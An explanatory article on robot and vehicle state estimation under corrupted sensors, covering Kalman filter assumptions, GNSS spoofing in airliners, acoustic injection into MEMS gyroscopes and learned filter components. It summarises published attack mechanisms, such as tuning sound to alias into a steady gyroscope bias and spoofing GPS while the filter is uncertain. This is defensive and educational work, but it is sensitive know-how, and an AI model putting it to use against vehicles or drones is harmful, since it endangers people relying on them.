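# How learned agents estimate their own state when sensors may be corrupted

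## What is state estimation, and in what ways can a sensor mislead it?

State estimation means working out a system's condition from incomplete and imperfect measurements. For a robot, vehicle or drone, the state consists of quantities such as position, velocity, orientation and joint angles. No sensor measures all of these directly and without error, so a state estimator combines sensor readings with a model of how the state changes over time. The control software then acts on the estimate. If the estimate places a robot half a metre to the left of its true position, the robot will steer half a metre wrong, even if the rest of its software works well.

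The standard estimator is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021), a paper on combining the filter with a neural network, lists radar tracking, ballistic missiles and the Apollo spacecraft among the filter's early uses. Engineers now replace or supplement more and more of the filter's parts with components learned from data. Both kinds of estimator rely on some description of how far, and in what way, a reading may differ from the true value. Any difference outside that description is corruption, whether an accident or an attacker caused it.

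### A robot with three sensors

A small delivery robot on wheels might carry three sensors. A receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), of which GPS is the best known, reports the robot's position about once a second, accurate to a few metres under open sky. A wheel odometer measures distance by counting the turns of the wheels. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) uses accelerometers to measure linear acceleration and gyroscopes to measure the rate of turning, and it reports perhaps a hundred times a second. This is an ordinary arrangement. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security, reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks. It describes ground robots as taking their global position from satellites or a map and their local motion from wheel encoders and an IMU, often with cameras or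 laser scanners added.

The odometer and the IMU measure change, so the robot has to add up many small readings to get a position, and their errors add up too. A gyroscope that reads 0.01 radians per second too high puts the heading off by 34 degrees after one minute. An accelerometer that reads 0.05 m/s² too high puts the position off by 90 metres in the same time, because the estimator integrates its readings twice. The satellite receiver's errors do not accumulate, but it is slow and noisy, and it fails under bridges and between tall buildings. Each sensor is therefore of little use alone, and the estimator has to decide how much weight to give each one at each moment.

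### Predict, then correct

The usual starting point is a state-space model, a pair of equations. The first describes how the state moves and the second how the sensors respond to it:

$$x_t = F x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = H x_t + v_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, for example position and velocity, and $y_t$ is the set of readings. The matrix $F$ describes the motion (new position equals old position plus velocity times the time step), and the matrix $H$ specifies which parts of the state each sensor measures. The term $w_t$ is the disturbance to the motion, and $v_t$ is the error in the readings. The filter makes the consequential assumption that both are random noise with known covariances $Q$ and $R$.

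At every time step the filter first predicts. It moves the old estimate forward through the motion model and widens its uncertainty:

$$\hat{x}_{t|t-1} = F \hat{x}_{t-1|t-1}, \qquad \Sigma_{t|t-1} = F \Sigma_{t-1|t-1} F^\top + Q$$

The subscript $t|t-1$ means "for time $t$, using readings up to $t-1$". The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance, the estimator's own statement of how large its errors are and how they are related. Then a reading arrives and the filter corrects:

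$$\Delta y_t = y_t - H\hat{x}_{t|t-1}, \qquad S_t = H\Sigma_{t|t-1}H^\top + R, \qquad K_t = \Sigma_{t|t-1}H^\top S_t^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_{t|t} = \hat{x}_{t|t-1} + K_t\,\Delta y_t, \qquad \Sigma_{t|t} = \Sigma_{t|t-1} - K_t S_t K_t^\top$$

The innovation $\Delta y_t$ is the difference between the sensor's reading and the reading the filter predicted. $S_t$ describes how large an innovation should be if the model is right. The gain $K_t$ is the weight that determines how far an innovation moves the estimate. It is high when the prediction is uncertain and the sensor is precise, and low in the opposite case.

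Suppose the robot's predicted position along a street is 50 m with a variance of 1 m² (a typical error of 1 m), and the satellite receiver has a variance of 9 m² (a typical error of 3 m). Then $S = 1 + 9 = 10$ and the gain is 1/10. A satellite fix of 60 m gives an innovation of 10 m, so the estimate moves by a tenth of that, to 51 m, and its variance falls to 0.9 m². If the next second of driving adds 0.1 m² of uncertainty, the variance returns to 1 m² and the next update has the same gain.

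Suppose now that the fix of 60 m was false and the robot was really at 50 m. If the following fixes are accurate, the 1 m error shrinks by a tenth each second and does little harm. If the receiver keeps reporting positions 10 m too far ahead, the error grows to 6.5 m after ten fixes and 9 m after twenty-two, and eventually approaches the full 10 m. A low gain only delays the effect of a persistent error. Meanwhile, the innovation shrinks as the estimate moves towards the false readings, so the sign that something was wrong fades too.

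The covariance gives no warning either. As Revach and colleagues point out, the innovation is the only term in the filter that depends on the observed data; neither formula for $\Sigma$ contains $y_t$. In the example the filter goes on stating a typical error of just under 1 m while the true error is 9 m. (Where motion or sensing is non-linear, as for a robot that turns, the extended Kalman filter uses local linear approximations in place of $F$ and $H$. The covariance then depends on the readings indirectly, through the point at which the filter linearises, which is hardly a safeguard.)

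Many filters use inertial readings in the prediction step rather than as part of $y_t$, because the IMU reports so often and describes motion directly. A false inertial reading then shifts the prediction itself and produces no innovation until another sensor's reading conflicts with that prediction.

### Partly trusted sensors

The gain is a kind of graded trust in a sensor's precision. It determines how much weight to give a sensor with a typical error of 3 m, and designers usually settle this in advance when they choose $R$. The equations above do not check whether a particular reading has anything to do with the robot's position.

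The robot cannot discard the satellite receiver, because without it the odometer and IMU errors grow without limit, but it also cannot accept every fix. Such a sensor is partly trusted, meaning the agent needs it and has to act on its readings while allowing for the chance that they are wrong in ways the data sheet does not describe.

Better security engineering reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) observe that cryptography can protect a digital message on its way from a sensor chip to a computer, but nothing can authenticate the measurement itself, the step in which a physical quantity becomes a voltage. GPS also has a weakness in its radio signal. In *SoK*, a survey of 71 papers on false sensor signals in robotic vehicles, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) attribute this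 weakness to the lack of signal authentication. The estimator can then only check whether a reading is consistent with the other sensors, the motion model and the recent past.

### Kinds of corruption

How much consistency can reveal depends on how the errors run over time and on whether several sensors go wrong together.

| Kind | Course over time | Independent between sensors? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Small errors of both signs at every reading; they average out | Usually; shared vibration can link them |
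| Outlier | One reading, or a few, far outside the expected noise, then normal again | Often; but a satellite signal reflected off a building can affect every receiver nearby |
| Bias and drift | An error of the same sign over many readings; in drift its size changes slowly | Usually; a common cause such as temperature can shift several sensors at once |
| Dropout | No readings for a while, or the last value over and over | Not if the cause is external: a tunnel or a jammer silences all satellite receivers |
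| Fault | Sudden and lasting: a stuck value, a wrong scale, much stronger noise | Mostly; a shared power supply or software defect breaks the rule |
| Spoofing (a false signal that the sensor accepts as real) | Whatever the attacker can produce, including an imitation of bias or drift | No; the attacker chooses the sensors |
| Crafted input to a network | Lasts while the pattern is in view; may come and go with angle and light | No; all networks that use the same camera see the same pattern |

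The kinds of corruption overlap, and an estimator receives only the readings, not what caused them. Zhang and colleagues grade attacks by the intensity of the error they introduce, and the lowest grade covers errors that nobody can distinguish from benign faults. A dropout, by contrast, is conspicuous. Xu and colleagues left jamming out of their survey partly because it just blocks the data and is generally easy to detect, whereas spoofing changes the data.

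The right-hand column matters because averaging, voting and cross-checking all depend on sensors not failing in the same way at the same time. How far that holds depends on the physics of each case. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how sensors respond to signals they were not meant to pick up, note that electrical interference sent along a power cable can reach every redundant sensor on that cable, so duplicates give no protection. They add that IMUs of different types usually resonate at different frequencies, which makes it hard to disturb two of them at once with sound.

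Crafted inputs need a separate row because the sensor may be working perfectly. The camera accurately records a printed or projected pattern, but the network that estimates position from the image gets it wrong. Zhang and colleagues report patches that corrupt the visual cues used to estimate a vehicle's pose. They also report an attack that projects light on the ground beneath a drone, so that its downward-facing camera picks up false stationary features and the drone drifts. A pattern prepared in advance becomes less effective when the vehicle moves, because distance and angle change how it appears in the image.

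### Describing an attacker

We can describe accidental sensor faults by how often they occur, and attacks by what the attacker can do. The same estimator may be safe against one attacker and fail completely against another. The main properties of an attacker are which sensors it can reach, how far it can shift their readings, and what it knows about the estimator.

To spoof GPS, an attacker transmits imitation satellite signals strong enough that the receiver loses the real ones and locks on to the false ones. The attacker can then shift the computed position. Xu and colleagues cite a demonstration against a vehicle from 40 m away. But a false reading has no effect unless it changes the state estimate. Zhang and colleagues, who traced attacks from sensor to physical consequence, state that a false satellite position leads to a false vehicle position only if the satellite receiver dominates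 the fusion, the combining of sensors into one estimate. The same condition applies to the path from a disturbed IMU.

In a Kalman filter, the gain determines how much a sensor dominates the estimate. In the example above, a fix that was wrong by 10 m moved the estimate by only 1 m. If the robot first drives through a long tunnel and its predicted variance grows to 81 m², the gain rises to 81/90, or 0.9, and the same false fix moves the estimate by 9 m in a single step. Xiao and colleagues report that Shen and colleagues found this weakness in a system for self-driving cars that combines GPS, a laser scanner and an IMU. When the other two sensors were highly uncertain, GPS became dominant, and an attacker could take over the fused position by spoofing it. How far an attacker can move the estimate therefore depends on the state of the filter, and an attacker can wait until the filter is uncertain.

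Zhang and colleagues describe how far an attacker can move a reading in terms of precision (whether the attacker controls the size of the error or merely causes one), continuity (whether the error holds in every frame or only some) and intensity. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a middling score for continuity. A larger error is not always more dangerous. Among the cases that Xu and colleagues collect, false inertial data can destabilise a drone at once and bring it down, while slight, continuous shifts of a GPS position can guide a car to the wrong destination.

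Attackers also differ in how much they know. An attacker may know details of the sensor, such as its resonant frequency, but nothing about the filter behind it. One who also knows the filter's $F$, $H$, $Q$ and $R$ and any alarm thresholds could calculate in advance what innovation a false reading will cause. According to Xiao and colleagues, most experimental studies let the attacker examine an identical device beforehand and then watch the target's behaviour for signs of success. Mathematical studies tend to assume the attacker knows more, often the complete model, because a guarantee against a well-informed attacker also holds against one who knows less. The two kinds of study can therefore reach different conclusions about the same estimator without contradicting each other.

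### Sound as a false motion signal

Sound can interfere with a robot's inertial sensors. These seem the hardest of its sensors to deceive from outside because they don't rely on radio signals or a view of the scene.

The inertial sensors in phones, drones and small robots are micro-electro-mechanical (MEMS) devices, in which a tiny mass hangs on springs. In an accelerometer the mass shifts when the device accelerates. In a gyroscope the mass vibrates constantly, and turning the device pushes it sideways. Sound close to the natural frequency of this structure makes the mass resonate, and the circuit that measures its displacement has no means of separating one cause from another. *Siren Song* (2025), a study of virtual- and augmented-reality headsets, writes the measured acceleration as a sum:

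$$\hat{s}(t) = s(t) + A_0\, s_a(t)$$

with $s(t)$ the true acceleration, $s_a(t)$ a sinusoidal term from the sound, and $A_0$ the factor by which the sound weakens on its way.

A fast oscillation averages to zero, so on its own it would add only noise, but two imperfections in the electronics can turn it into something more like a bias. The first is an amplifier that saturates unevenly, which clips one side of the wave more than the other and leaves a constant offset. The second is aliasing. The sensor's converter typically takes tens or hundreds of samples a second, while the sound oscillates thousands of times. If the sound frequency is $F = nF_S + \varepsilon$, where $F_S$ is the sampling rate and $n$ is a whole number, the samples trace out a slow wave of frequency $\varepsilon$, much as a spoked wheel on film seems to turn slowly or stand still. When $\varepsilon = 0$, every sample falls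 at the same point on the wave, so the output is constant.

That constant is hard to hold in a finished product. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) showed that any drift in the sampling rate shifts the output frequency by $n$ times as much. For a 20,000 Hz tone and 200 samples a second, $n$ is 100, so a drift of 0.01 Hz shifts the output frequency by 1 Hz. The false signal then alternates between positive and negative, and the heading error it causes cancels over each cycle. The paper's contribution was to show that an attacker can prevent this cancellation by varying the sound while watching how the device reacts. Under this attack, the gyroscope of a stationary iPhone 5 recorded a rotation of 17.6 radians, almost three full turns, in about 25 seconds.

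The team tested 25 devices, including self-balancing scooters, small robots, camera stabilisers, phones and virtual-reality equipment. Sound affected 23 of them. Seventeen were open to what the study calls implicit control, in which the attacker pushes the device's behaviour in a chosen direction. Two more responded to control only very weakly, and in four the sound merely disrupted operation. Among the self-balancing and stabilising devices, the longest distance at which sound had any visible effect was 7.8 m, for a small robot, and for several others it was about a metre or less. To control a device, the attacker had to be within roughly a third to a half of its maximum distance. The team tested the scooters with their wheels off the ground.

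Tu and colleagues also found that attacking gyroscopes was more effective than attacking accelerometers. They suggest this is because most devices derive heading mainly from the gyroscope and use the accelerometer, which senses the direction of gravity, as a slow correction. In filter terms, the attack works best on the sensor that drives the prediction. The correction still helped on the stabilisers, where false angles about two of the axes faded as the system recalibrated itself.

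Later surveys mostly confirm the effect but qualify the danger. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted that all openly reported attacks of this kind had taken place in laboratories. Five years later, Xiao and colleagues gave 7.7 m as the longest range shown for an acoustic attack on non-acoustic sensors. They added that the attacker has to know the target's resonant frequency and usually needs an audio amplifier, which makes the attack less portable. They also reported that feedback control can either suppress or worsen the effect. A drone's flight controller is immune to most sinusoidal disturbances of the gyroscope, for example those above about 5 Hz, because the airframe does not follow them. But a stabiliser that corrects for motion that never happened shakes the device it is meant to steady. They wrote that errors in sensors of this kind grow exponentially. That may be true inside a feedback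 loop, but under simple integration heading error grows linearly and position error grows quadratically.

The most developed demonstration so far concerns the gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady using its own gyroscope. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to make the mount correct for rotations that had not happened. This shifted the picture sideways, and the software tracking a person switched to someone else nearby. The paper reports a 95.5% success rate in physical trials, but that includes trials in which the tracker lost its target without switching. It switched to the wrong person in 79.1% of trials. Most of these trials took place on a bench. In flight, against a commercial drone's built-in tracker, the attack caused a switch in 60% of trials and either a switch or a loss in 80%.

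The test conditions favored the attacker. In the flight tests, the sound came from a transducer fixed to the gimbal housing, so an attacker would need access to the drone beforehand. In the bench tests, a loudspeaker worked from about 10 cm away. Li and colleagues think that long-range ultrasonic emitters or lasers might extend the distance beyond 100 m, but they did not test this.

Their simulations also showed a risk in the software further along the chain. Trackers that designers had hardened against look-alike objects or camera shake switched targets more often than simpler ones, apparently because they held on to a corrupted track that a simpler tracker would have lost. Their confidence scores stayed about the same before and after the attack.

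## What does the standard filter assume about noise, and what happens when it is wrong?

A Kalman filter weights each reading according to five assumptions about sensor errors: they average to zero, they are independent from one reading to the next, they are independent between sensors, their covariance is known to the designer, and they follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). A one-dimensional example shows what each assumption contributes.

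An object wanders at random along a line. At every step it moves by a random amount with variance 1, and a sensor reads its position with an error of variance 2:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t, \qquad Q = 1, \quad R = 2$$

After a few readings, the filter settles into a steady cycle. The corrected estimate has error variance 1. The next movement adds 1, so the prediction has variance 2, and the innovation has variance 2 + 2 = 4. The gain is therefore 2/4 = 0.5, and the correction brings the variance back to 1. From then on, each reading moves the estimate halfway from the prediction to the reading.

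### What each assumption does in the derivation

Write $e^-$ for the error of the prediction and $P^-$ for its variance. If the filter corrects with some gain $K$, the error that remains is

$$e = (1-K)\,e^- - K v$$

When the prediction error and the sensor error both average to zero, so does $e$, whatever the gain. This is the only work that the zero-mean assumption does, but nothing else in the filter can do it instead. The average squared error is

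$$E[e^2] = (1-K)^2 P^- + K^2 R - 2K(1-K)\,E[e^- v]$$

The prediction error is a mixture of past disturbances and past sensor errors. If the new sensor error is uncorrelated with both, the last term vanishes. This step uses the assumption that noise is independent over time. Minimising the other two terms gives $K = P^-/(P^- + R)$, the filter's usual gain. To compute $K$, the designer must know $R$ and also $Q$, because $P^-$ depends on $Q$.

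With several sensors, $R$ becomes a matrix whose off-diagonal entries measure how the errors of each pair of sensors vary together. These entries can take any valid values, so the filter doesn't require sensor errors to be independent. Designers often assume independence anyway, setting the entries to zero because they have no better figures.

If the errors have zero mean, are uncorrelated and have known variances, the standard filter has the smallest average squared error of any linear estimator, meaning any weighted sum of the readings. The errors don't have to be independent or Gaussian for this result. If the initial uncertainty, the disturbances and the sensor errors are all Gaussian, no estimator of any kind does better, and the estimate and its covariance together contain everything that can be learned about the state from the readings.

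The gap between the two guarantees, which robust filters exploit, can be very wide. For example, a sensor might be exactly right in 199 readings out of 200 and wrong by 20, in either direction with equal chance, in the other. Its error has mean zero and variance 400/200 = 2. If the failures are independent, this sensor meets every assumption except the last. The Kalman filter is then the best linear estimator, and its average squared error is 1, as it computes. But a crude non-linear rule, which accepts each reading unless it lies more than 10 from the last estimate, has an average squared error of about 0.005. It is exact except in the one step in 200 when it rejects the reading and uses the prediction instead.

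### Breaking the assumptions one at a time

A single reading that is 20 too high produces an innovation of about 20. The typical size under the filter's model is 2, and Gaussian noise would practically never produce one this large. The gain stays at 0.5 anyway, so the estimate moves by 10. If the later readings are good, the error halves with each one, to 5, then 2.5, and is below 0.1 after seven. Because the update is linear, there is no limit on how far an outlier can move the estimate, and one of 2,000 would move it by 1,000. The filter reports an error variance of 1 throughout.

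Bias does more lasting damage. As with the delivery robot's false satellite fixes, a constant error passes into the estimate in full. If the sensor starts to read 4 too high and stays that way, the estimate ends up 4 too high as well, and after a few steps the innovations look normal again. The average squared error is then 17, the usual 1 plus the squared bias of 16, while the filter's own error estimate stays at 1. Designers often add the bias to the state and estimate it too. That works when another sensor or the motion model can reveal the bias, but neither can in this example, because a wandering object seen through one offset sensor produces the same readings as a wandering object 4 units further along seen through an accurate one.

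Errors that change slowly fall between noise and bias. If the sensor error still has a mean of zero and a variance of 2, but each error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous one, the true error variance of the estimate rises to about 2.1. This happens because the filter treats successive readings as independent evidence, although their errors are mostly the same.

Wrong covariances can do modest or severe harm. If the sensor's real variance is 8 and the designer entered 2, the true error variance is 3 instead of the reported 1. The innovations then have variance 12 instead of 4, so a check on their size could reveal the mistake. Underestimating the motion is worse. A designer who believes that the object stands still sets $Q$ to zero, and the filter then averages all readings since the start. After 100 readings, new ones hardly move the estimate, and the filter reports an error variance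 of 0.02 when the true figure is about 33.

Engineers call this kind of breakdown divergence, though the word has more than one use. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026), a dataset of drone flights, uses it for a filter whose covariance grows out of control. In the case just described, the covariance shrinks while the error grows, which is surely more dangerous for any software that relies on the filter's stated accuracy.

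The covariances are also hard to get right in practice. According to Kabaoglu and Sariel, they change over time, depend heavily on calibration and differ between pieces of hardware, and manufacturers often supply only average values, if any. The zero-mean assumption does not hold well on a real drone either, because strong vibration adds bias as well as noise to accelerometers and gyroscopes, and a badly calibrated barometer can drift for a long time.

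### Two sensors with one error

Suppose the single sensor is replaced with two, each with an error variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the average of the two readings has variance 2, so the filter behaves as before, with a gain of 0.5 and a reported variance of 1. If both sensors instead have the same error at every moment, averaging doesn't reduce it. The combined reading still has variance 4, and the true error variance of the estimate is 5/3, or about 1.67.

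A filter that knew about the shared error would achieve 1.56, which is hardly better. So the accuracy lost by wrongly assuming independence is small here. The larger fault is in the reported accuracy, and it gets worse as the designer adds more sensors of the same kind:

| Sensors with the same error | Variance the filter reports | True error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
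| 4 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 2.86 |

With many copies of the same reading, the estimate's true variance approaches 4, the variance of a single raw reading. Adding sensors makes the estimate less accurate even as the filter reports a smaller variance. Comparing the sensors with each other would not reveal the error, because their readings are identical.

### Satellite navigation in aircraft

Airliners offer a well-documented case. An airliner usually has satellite receivers, equipment that measures distance and direction to radio beacons on the ground, and an inertial reference system (IRS), which works out position from its own accelerometers and gyroscopes. The IRS drifts, but it needs no outside signal, so it is a natural backup when satellite navigation fails. The estimators are conventional filters combined with fixed selection rules, so machine learning had no part in what went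 wrong.

Interference with satellite signals is either jamming, which blocks reception, or spoofing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers both in a guide for pilots, first published in December 2025 and updated in 2026. According to its definition of spoofing, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), the effects may start immediately or after a delay, and they can persist after the spoofing ends.

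Crews usually notice jamming immediately. Spoofing is harder to detect and sometimes triggers no cockpit warning, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (IO+, 2026) reports that around fifty aircraft had disrupted GPS for about twenty minutes over the country in November 2026. Dutch air traffic control thought the likely cause was jamming, the milder form of interference. The crews of seven aircraft bound for Schiphol reported the problem and landed safely using other systems.

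Spoofing can corrupt the backups too. OPSGROUP, an organisation of pilots and others in international flight operations, gathered 950 participants to study the problem. Its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) distinguishes two generations of inertial equipment. A traditional inertial reference system receives no GPS data, so spoofing in flight cannot affect it, though it can start from a wrong position if the crew aligns it on the ground with a spoofed one. Hybrid units, introduced from about 2010, use GPS to correct inertial drift. This makes them more accurate in normal conditions, but during spoofing it lets false GPS positions introduce errors.

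The hybrid units also calculate a purely inertial position, which spoofing doesn't affect, but the rest of the aircraft may not use it. The flight management system, the computer that navigates the planned route, used to choose among position sources in a fixed order of preference. Newer versions look for the source with the highest accuracy. A spoofed receiver can report high integrity, meaning that its position is supposedly trustworthy, and the computer may then choose it. If there is a hybrid inertial input, the computer selects that most often. The aircraft may drift or turn off its route without the crew noticing at first.

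Ground radio beacons don't depend on satellites, so they should expose the mistake, but the flight computer chooses which beacons to use by comparing their stored locations with the aircraft's supposed position. OPSGROUP reports that if that position is false, the computer rejects the real beacons as too far away. A false reading from one source has then excluded a second source that was working properly and contaminated a third. This is worse than the two-sensor example, where the good evidence was absent from the start.

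The receiver's integrity check fails for a similar reason. It recomputes the position several times, leaving out one satellite each time, and looks for a solution that fits much better than the others. This finds one faulty satellite among many sound ones. But when a spoofer imitates all the satellites consistently, every solution fits. OPSGROUP notes that the check was never meant to protect against spoofing.

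False data can also outlast the false signal. Receivers store each satellite's orbital data with an expiry time, and spoofers often broadcast a time some hours in the future. An aircraft may leave the affected area, pick up real satellites and show a correct position. When satellites that the spoofer imitated later rise above the horizon, the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits in its memory, and the position gets worse as more of them appear. OPSGROUP presents this as a plausible worst case. Its main evidence is the erratic track of one flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, which looked neither like a drifting inertial system nor like a healthy receiver. The explanation fits the track, but the group did not examine the receiver. More broadly, in an IATA sample of about 370,000 flights, recovery after interference took more than 30 minutes in a significant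 number of cases.

The updated FAA guide stresses cross-checking against sources that do not depend on satellites, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. A hybrid inertial position depends partly on GPS, even though it comes from a box labelled "inertial", so a crew that used it to check GPS would be comparing GPS partly with itself.

### How common the interference is

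Each available count of interference covers only part of it, and the counts measure different things. IATA's programme, which uses recorded aircraft data rather than voluntary reports, found 28.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The rate thus doubled in three years, then nearly levelled off at a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures count losses of signal. IATA was still developing a separate measure for spoofing in February 2026.

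Spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in early 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), an extract from the same report, gives a total of 41,000 flights for the month from 15 July. Growth since then has been uneven. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка* relays the Telegraph's counts of flights spoofed on 1 August: 27 in 2023, 1,394 in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Single days are weak evidence of a trend, but the 2026 count was still far above the 2023 one. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, CNN, April 2026) cites an estimate by Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks such incidents, that interference of all kinds affects around 900 flights a day.

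GPS interference has decreased in some regions. Latvia's air navigation provider recorded 848 cases from January to October 2026, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (bb.lv, *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла*, 2026). It recorded only 26 in all of 2022.

Most of this interference is a side effect of military action against drones and missiles. OPSGROUP found no example of a direct, targeted attack on a civilian aircraft. Crews can usually fall back on other instruments, and Latvia's aviation authority says that the interference does not endanger flights there. OPSGROUP was far more worried, most of all about the system that warns pilots of approaching terrain. The enhanced version of that system depends on GPS position and altitude, and it can give false alarms long after the spoofing has stopped. According to the FAA guide, which Hunt quotes, once crews lose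 trust in such systems, "it can be difficult to regain".

### Estimation failures in ordinary drone flights

This can happen without an adversary. The dataset that Kabaoglu and Sariel published contains 1,396 real flights by small four-rotor drones, totaling a little over 52 hours, with no deliberately introduced faults. The drones ran PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot whose main estimator is a conventional extended Kalman filter. Human experts looked for stretches where the estimated motion did not fit the other evidence. They had no independent record of the true position, so they compared the sensors with each other and with the motor commands.

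The experts found nothing wrong in 900 flights, or 64%, and could not classify the odd behaviour in another 141. The remaining 355 flights, about a quarter, had at least one identified anomaly, although the anomalous stretches made up just under 5% of flying time. These shares are not failure rates for drones in general, because many logs come from aircraft still in development and most of the flying took place indoors.

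| Kind of anomaly | Flights | Marked as anomalous, average per affected flight |
|---|---|---|
| External position (from cameras, laser scanners and similar) | 197 | 23 seconds |
| Altitude | 78 | 20 seconds |
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | 16 seconds |
| Global position (satellite) | 41 | 53 seconds |

The durations are rough because the experts marked regions of interest rather than exact start and end times. But tens of seconds cover many sensor readings, so the problems in these flights look more like the example's bias and slowly changing error than its isolated outlier. A fixed gain handles those two kinds of error worst.

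In one flight, the drone's estimated sideways position drifted away from zero and then jumped back, while its tilt hardly changed. The drone would have had to lean to really move that way. Kabaoglu and Sariel think the filter was probably poorly tuned, so that its covariance settings didn't match the real noise or data rates, though they also mention that the software may have forced a reset.

In another flight, the filter made the opposite error. The autopilot repeatedly raised and lowered the thrust, and the distance sensor showed the height changing accordingly, but the estimated height did not change. Kabaoglu and Sariel conclude that the filter had rejected the sudden change as an outlier. PX4's filter evidently did more than the plain update, which would have moved the estimate at least part of the way toward the sensor reading.

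The random-walk example has the same ambiguity. An innovation of 20 can mean that the sensor is wrong by 20, or that something has pushed the object 20 units along the line, which has almost no probability under the model. With a gain of 0.5, the estimate is wrong by 10 after the first reading in both cases and recovers over the next few. A filter that discards the reading is right in the first case and wrong by 20 in the second, and it stays wrong until it stops discarding readings. The innovation alone is not enough to tell which case it is, though in the drone example the logged thrust commands could be.

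## Where do learned components enter an estimator, and what does each assume?

Engineers find it hard to specify in advance when to trust a reading, as in the case of the PX4 filter that discarded a real change of height. They can instead record many runs, usually along with the true state measured by a more accurate instrument, and fit some or all of the estimator to the recordings. A neural network can provide the sensor model, the noise covariances, the gain, the motion model or the entire estimator. The designer then no longer has to know the noise, but usually has to assume that readings in deployment will go wrong in the same ways, and about as often, as they did in the recordings.

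### Networks that turn raw data into a measurement

Nobody can write down a matrix $H$ that predicts the million pixels of a camera image from a robot's position, so a differentiable filter places a network between the camera and the filter. *How to Train Your Differentiable Filter* (Kloss, Martius and Bohg, 2020) examines a design in which this sensor network receives the raw image and outputs a compact reading $z_t$, such as the position of an object, and a covariance $R_t$ for that image. The filter treats $z_t$ like the output of an ordinary sensor, so $H$ only has to select the parts of the state that $z_t$ contains. Another network can output $Q_t$ from the current state and the control command.

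The noise therefore depends on the input. One of their tasks is to track a simulated red disc that other discs sometimes cover. $R_t$ should be small while the disc is visible and large when it is hidden, because the network's estimate of its position is then only a guess. In the random-walk example, where the prediction has variance 2, an $R$ of 2 gives a gain of 0.5 and an $R$ of 200 gives a gain of about 0.01, so the filter relies almost entirely on its motion model until the disc reappears. Kloss and colleagues credit the idea to an earlier differentiable Kalman filter, which tracked hidden objects far better once its noise depended on the image.

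The network can learn $R_t$ from images without labelled values of $R_t$, because the filter's predict and correct steps consist of additions, multiplications and matrix inversions, which are all differentiable. Training runs the filter over a recorded sequence, compares each estimate with the true state, and uses the chain rule to calculate how each network weight affected the error. If a correction towards $z_t$ made the estimate worse, training raises $R_t$ for similar images. (Particle filters represent the belief by weighted samples, and gradients can't pass through the step that redraws them.) To guarantee a valid covariance, the network outputs a triangular matrix $L_t$, and the filter uses $L_t L_t^\top$ as $R_t$.

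Kloss and colleagues compare two training losses. One is the squared error of the estimate. The other is the negative log-likelihood, which also involves the reported covariance:

$$L_{\text{NLL}} = \frac{1}{2T}\sum_t \left( \log|\Sigma_t| + e_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} e_t \right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the difference between the true state and the estimate. The choice matters a great deal to anyone who later wants to check the filter.

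The filter still assumes zero-mean Gaussian errors around the network's output, so no value of $R_t$ can represent a consistent bias, such as placing the disc too far to the left. The design also relies on $R_t$ being large whenever $z_t$ is inaccurate. Training enforces this for the kinds of bad image in the recordings, such as those where the disc is hidden, but it does not prevent the network from outputting a wrong position with a small covariance when the image contains a printed pattern crafted to mislead it.

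The raw data can also be inertial. In *Differentiable Filtering for Inertial Odometry*, Gu and Zou (2026) trained a network that takes a window of accelerometer and gyroscope samples from a walking person and outputs the person's displacement, with a variance for each of the three directions. They first trained it on true displacements, then froze most of the network and retrained its output layers on the position error of the whole filter. On held-out walks, this second stage reduced the mean absolute position error by 7.7%.

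The accuracy comes from regularities in how people walk, so the network assumes that whoever carries the sensor moves like the people in the training data. The design also strains an older assumption, required by the standard update, that the measurement's error is unrelated to the prediction's. The filter predicts by integrating the same inertial samples that the network converts into its measurement, and the software uses the integrated gyroscope signal to rotate those samples before the network receives them. If sound makes the gyroscope register a turn that never happened, the false turn enters both the prediction and the measurement. The filter still computes an innovation, but it compares the sensor partly with itself, as happened with the hybrid inertial units in airliners.

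### Networks that predict the noise or the bias

A more modest approach leaves the measurement unchanged and uses a network only to set its covariance. *AI-IMU Dead-Reckoning* (Brossard, Barrau and Bonnabel, 2019) does this for a car that navigates by its IMU alone. Because no other sensor corrects the drift, the filter assumes that the car hardly moves sideways or up and down relative to its own body. Each assumption enters the filter as a pseudo-measurement of zero velocity in that direction, with some covariance. The assumptions hold well on a straight road but less well in a bend, so their covariance should change from moment to moment.

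The network receives the last fifteen inertial samples, which cover 0.15 seconds, and outputs two numbers that scale the designer's initial variances:

$$N = \mathrm{diag}\left(\sigma_{\text{lat}}^2\,10^{3\tanh z^{\text{lat}}},\ \sigma_{\text{up}}^2\,10^{3\tanh z^{\text{up}}}\right)$$

Each variance can range from a thousandth to a thousand times its initial value. The training loss is the filter's drift over stretches of 100 to 800 m, as a percentage of the distance travelled. The network has only 6,210 parameters.

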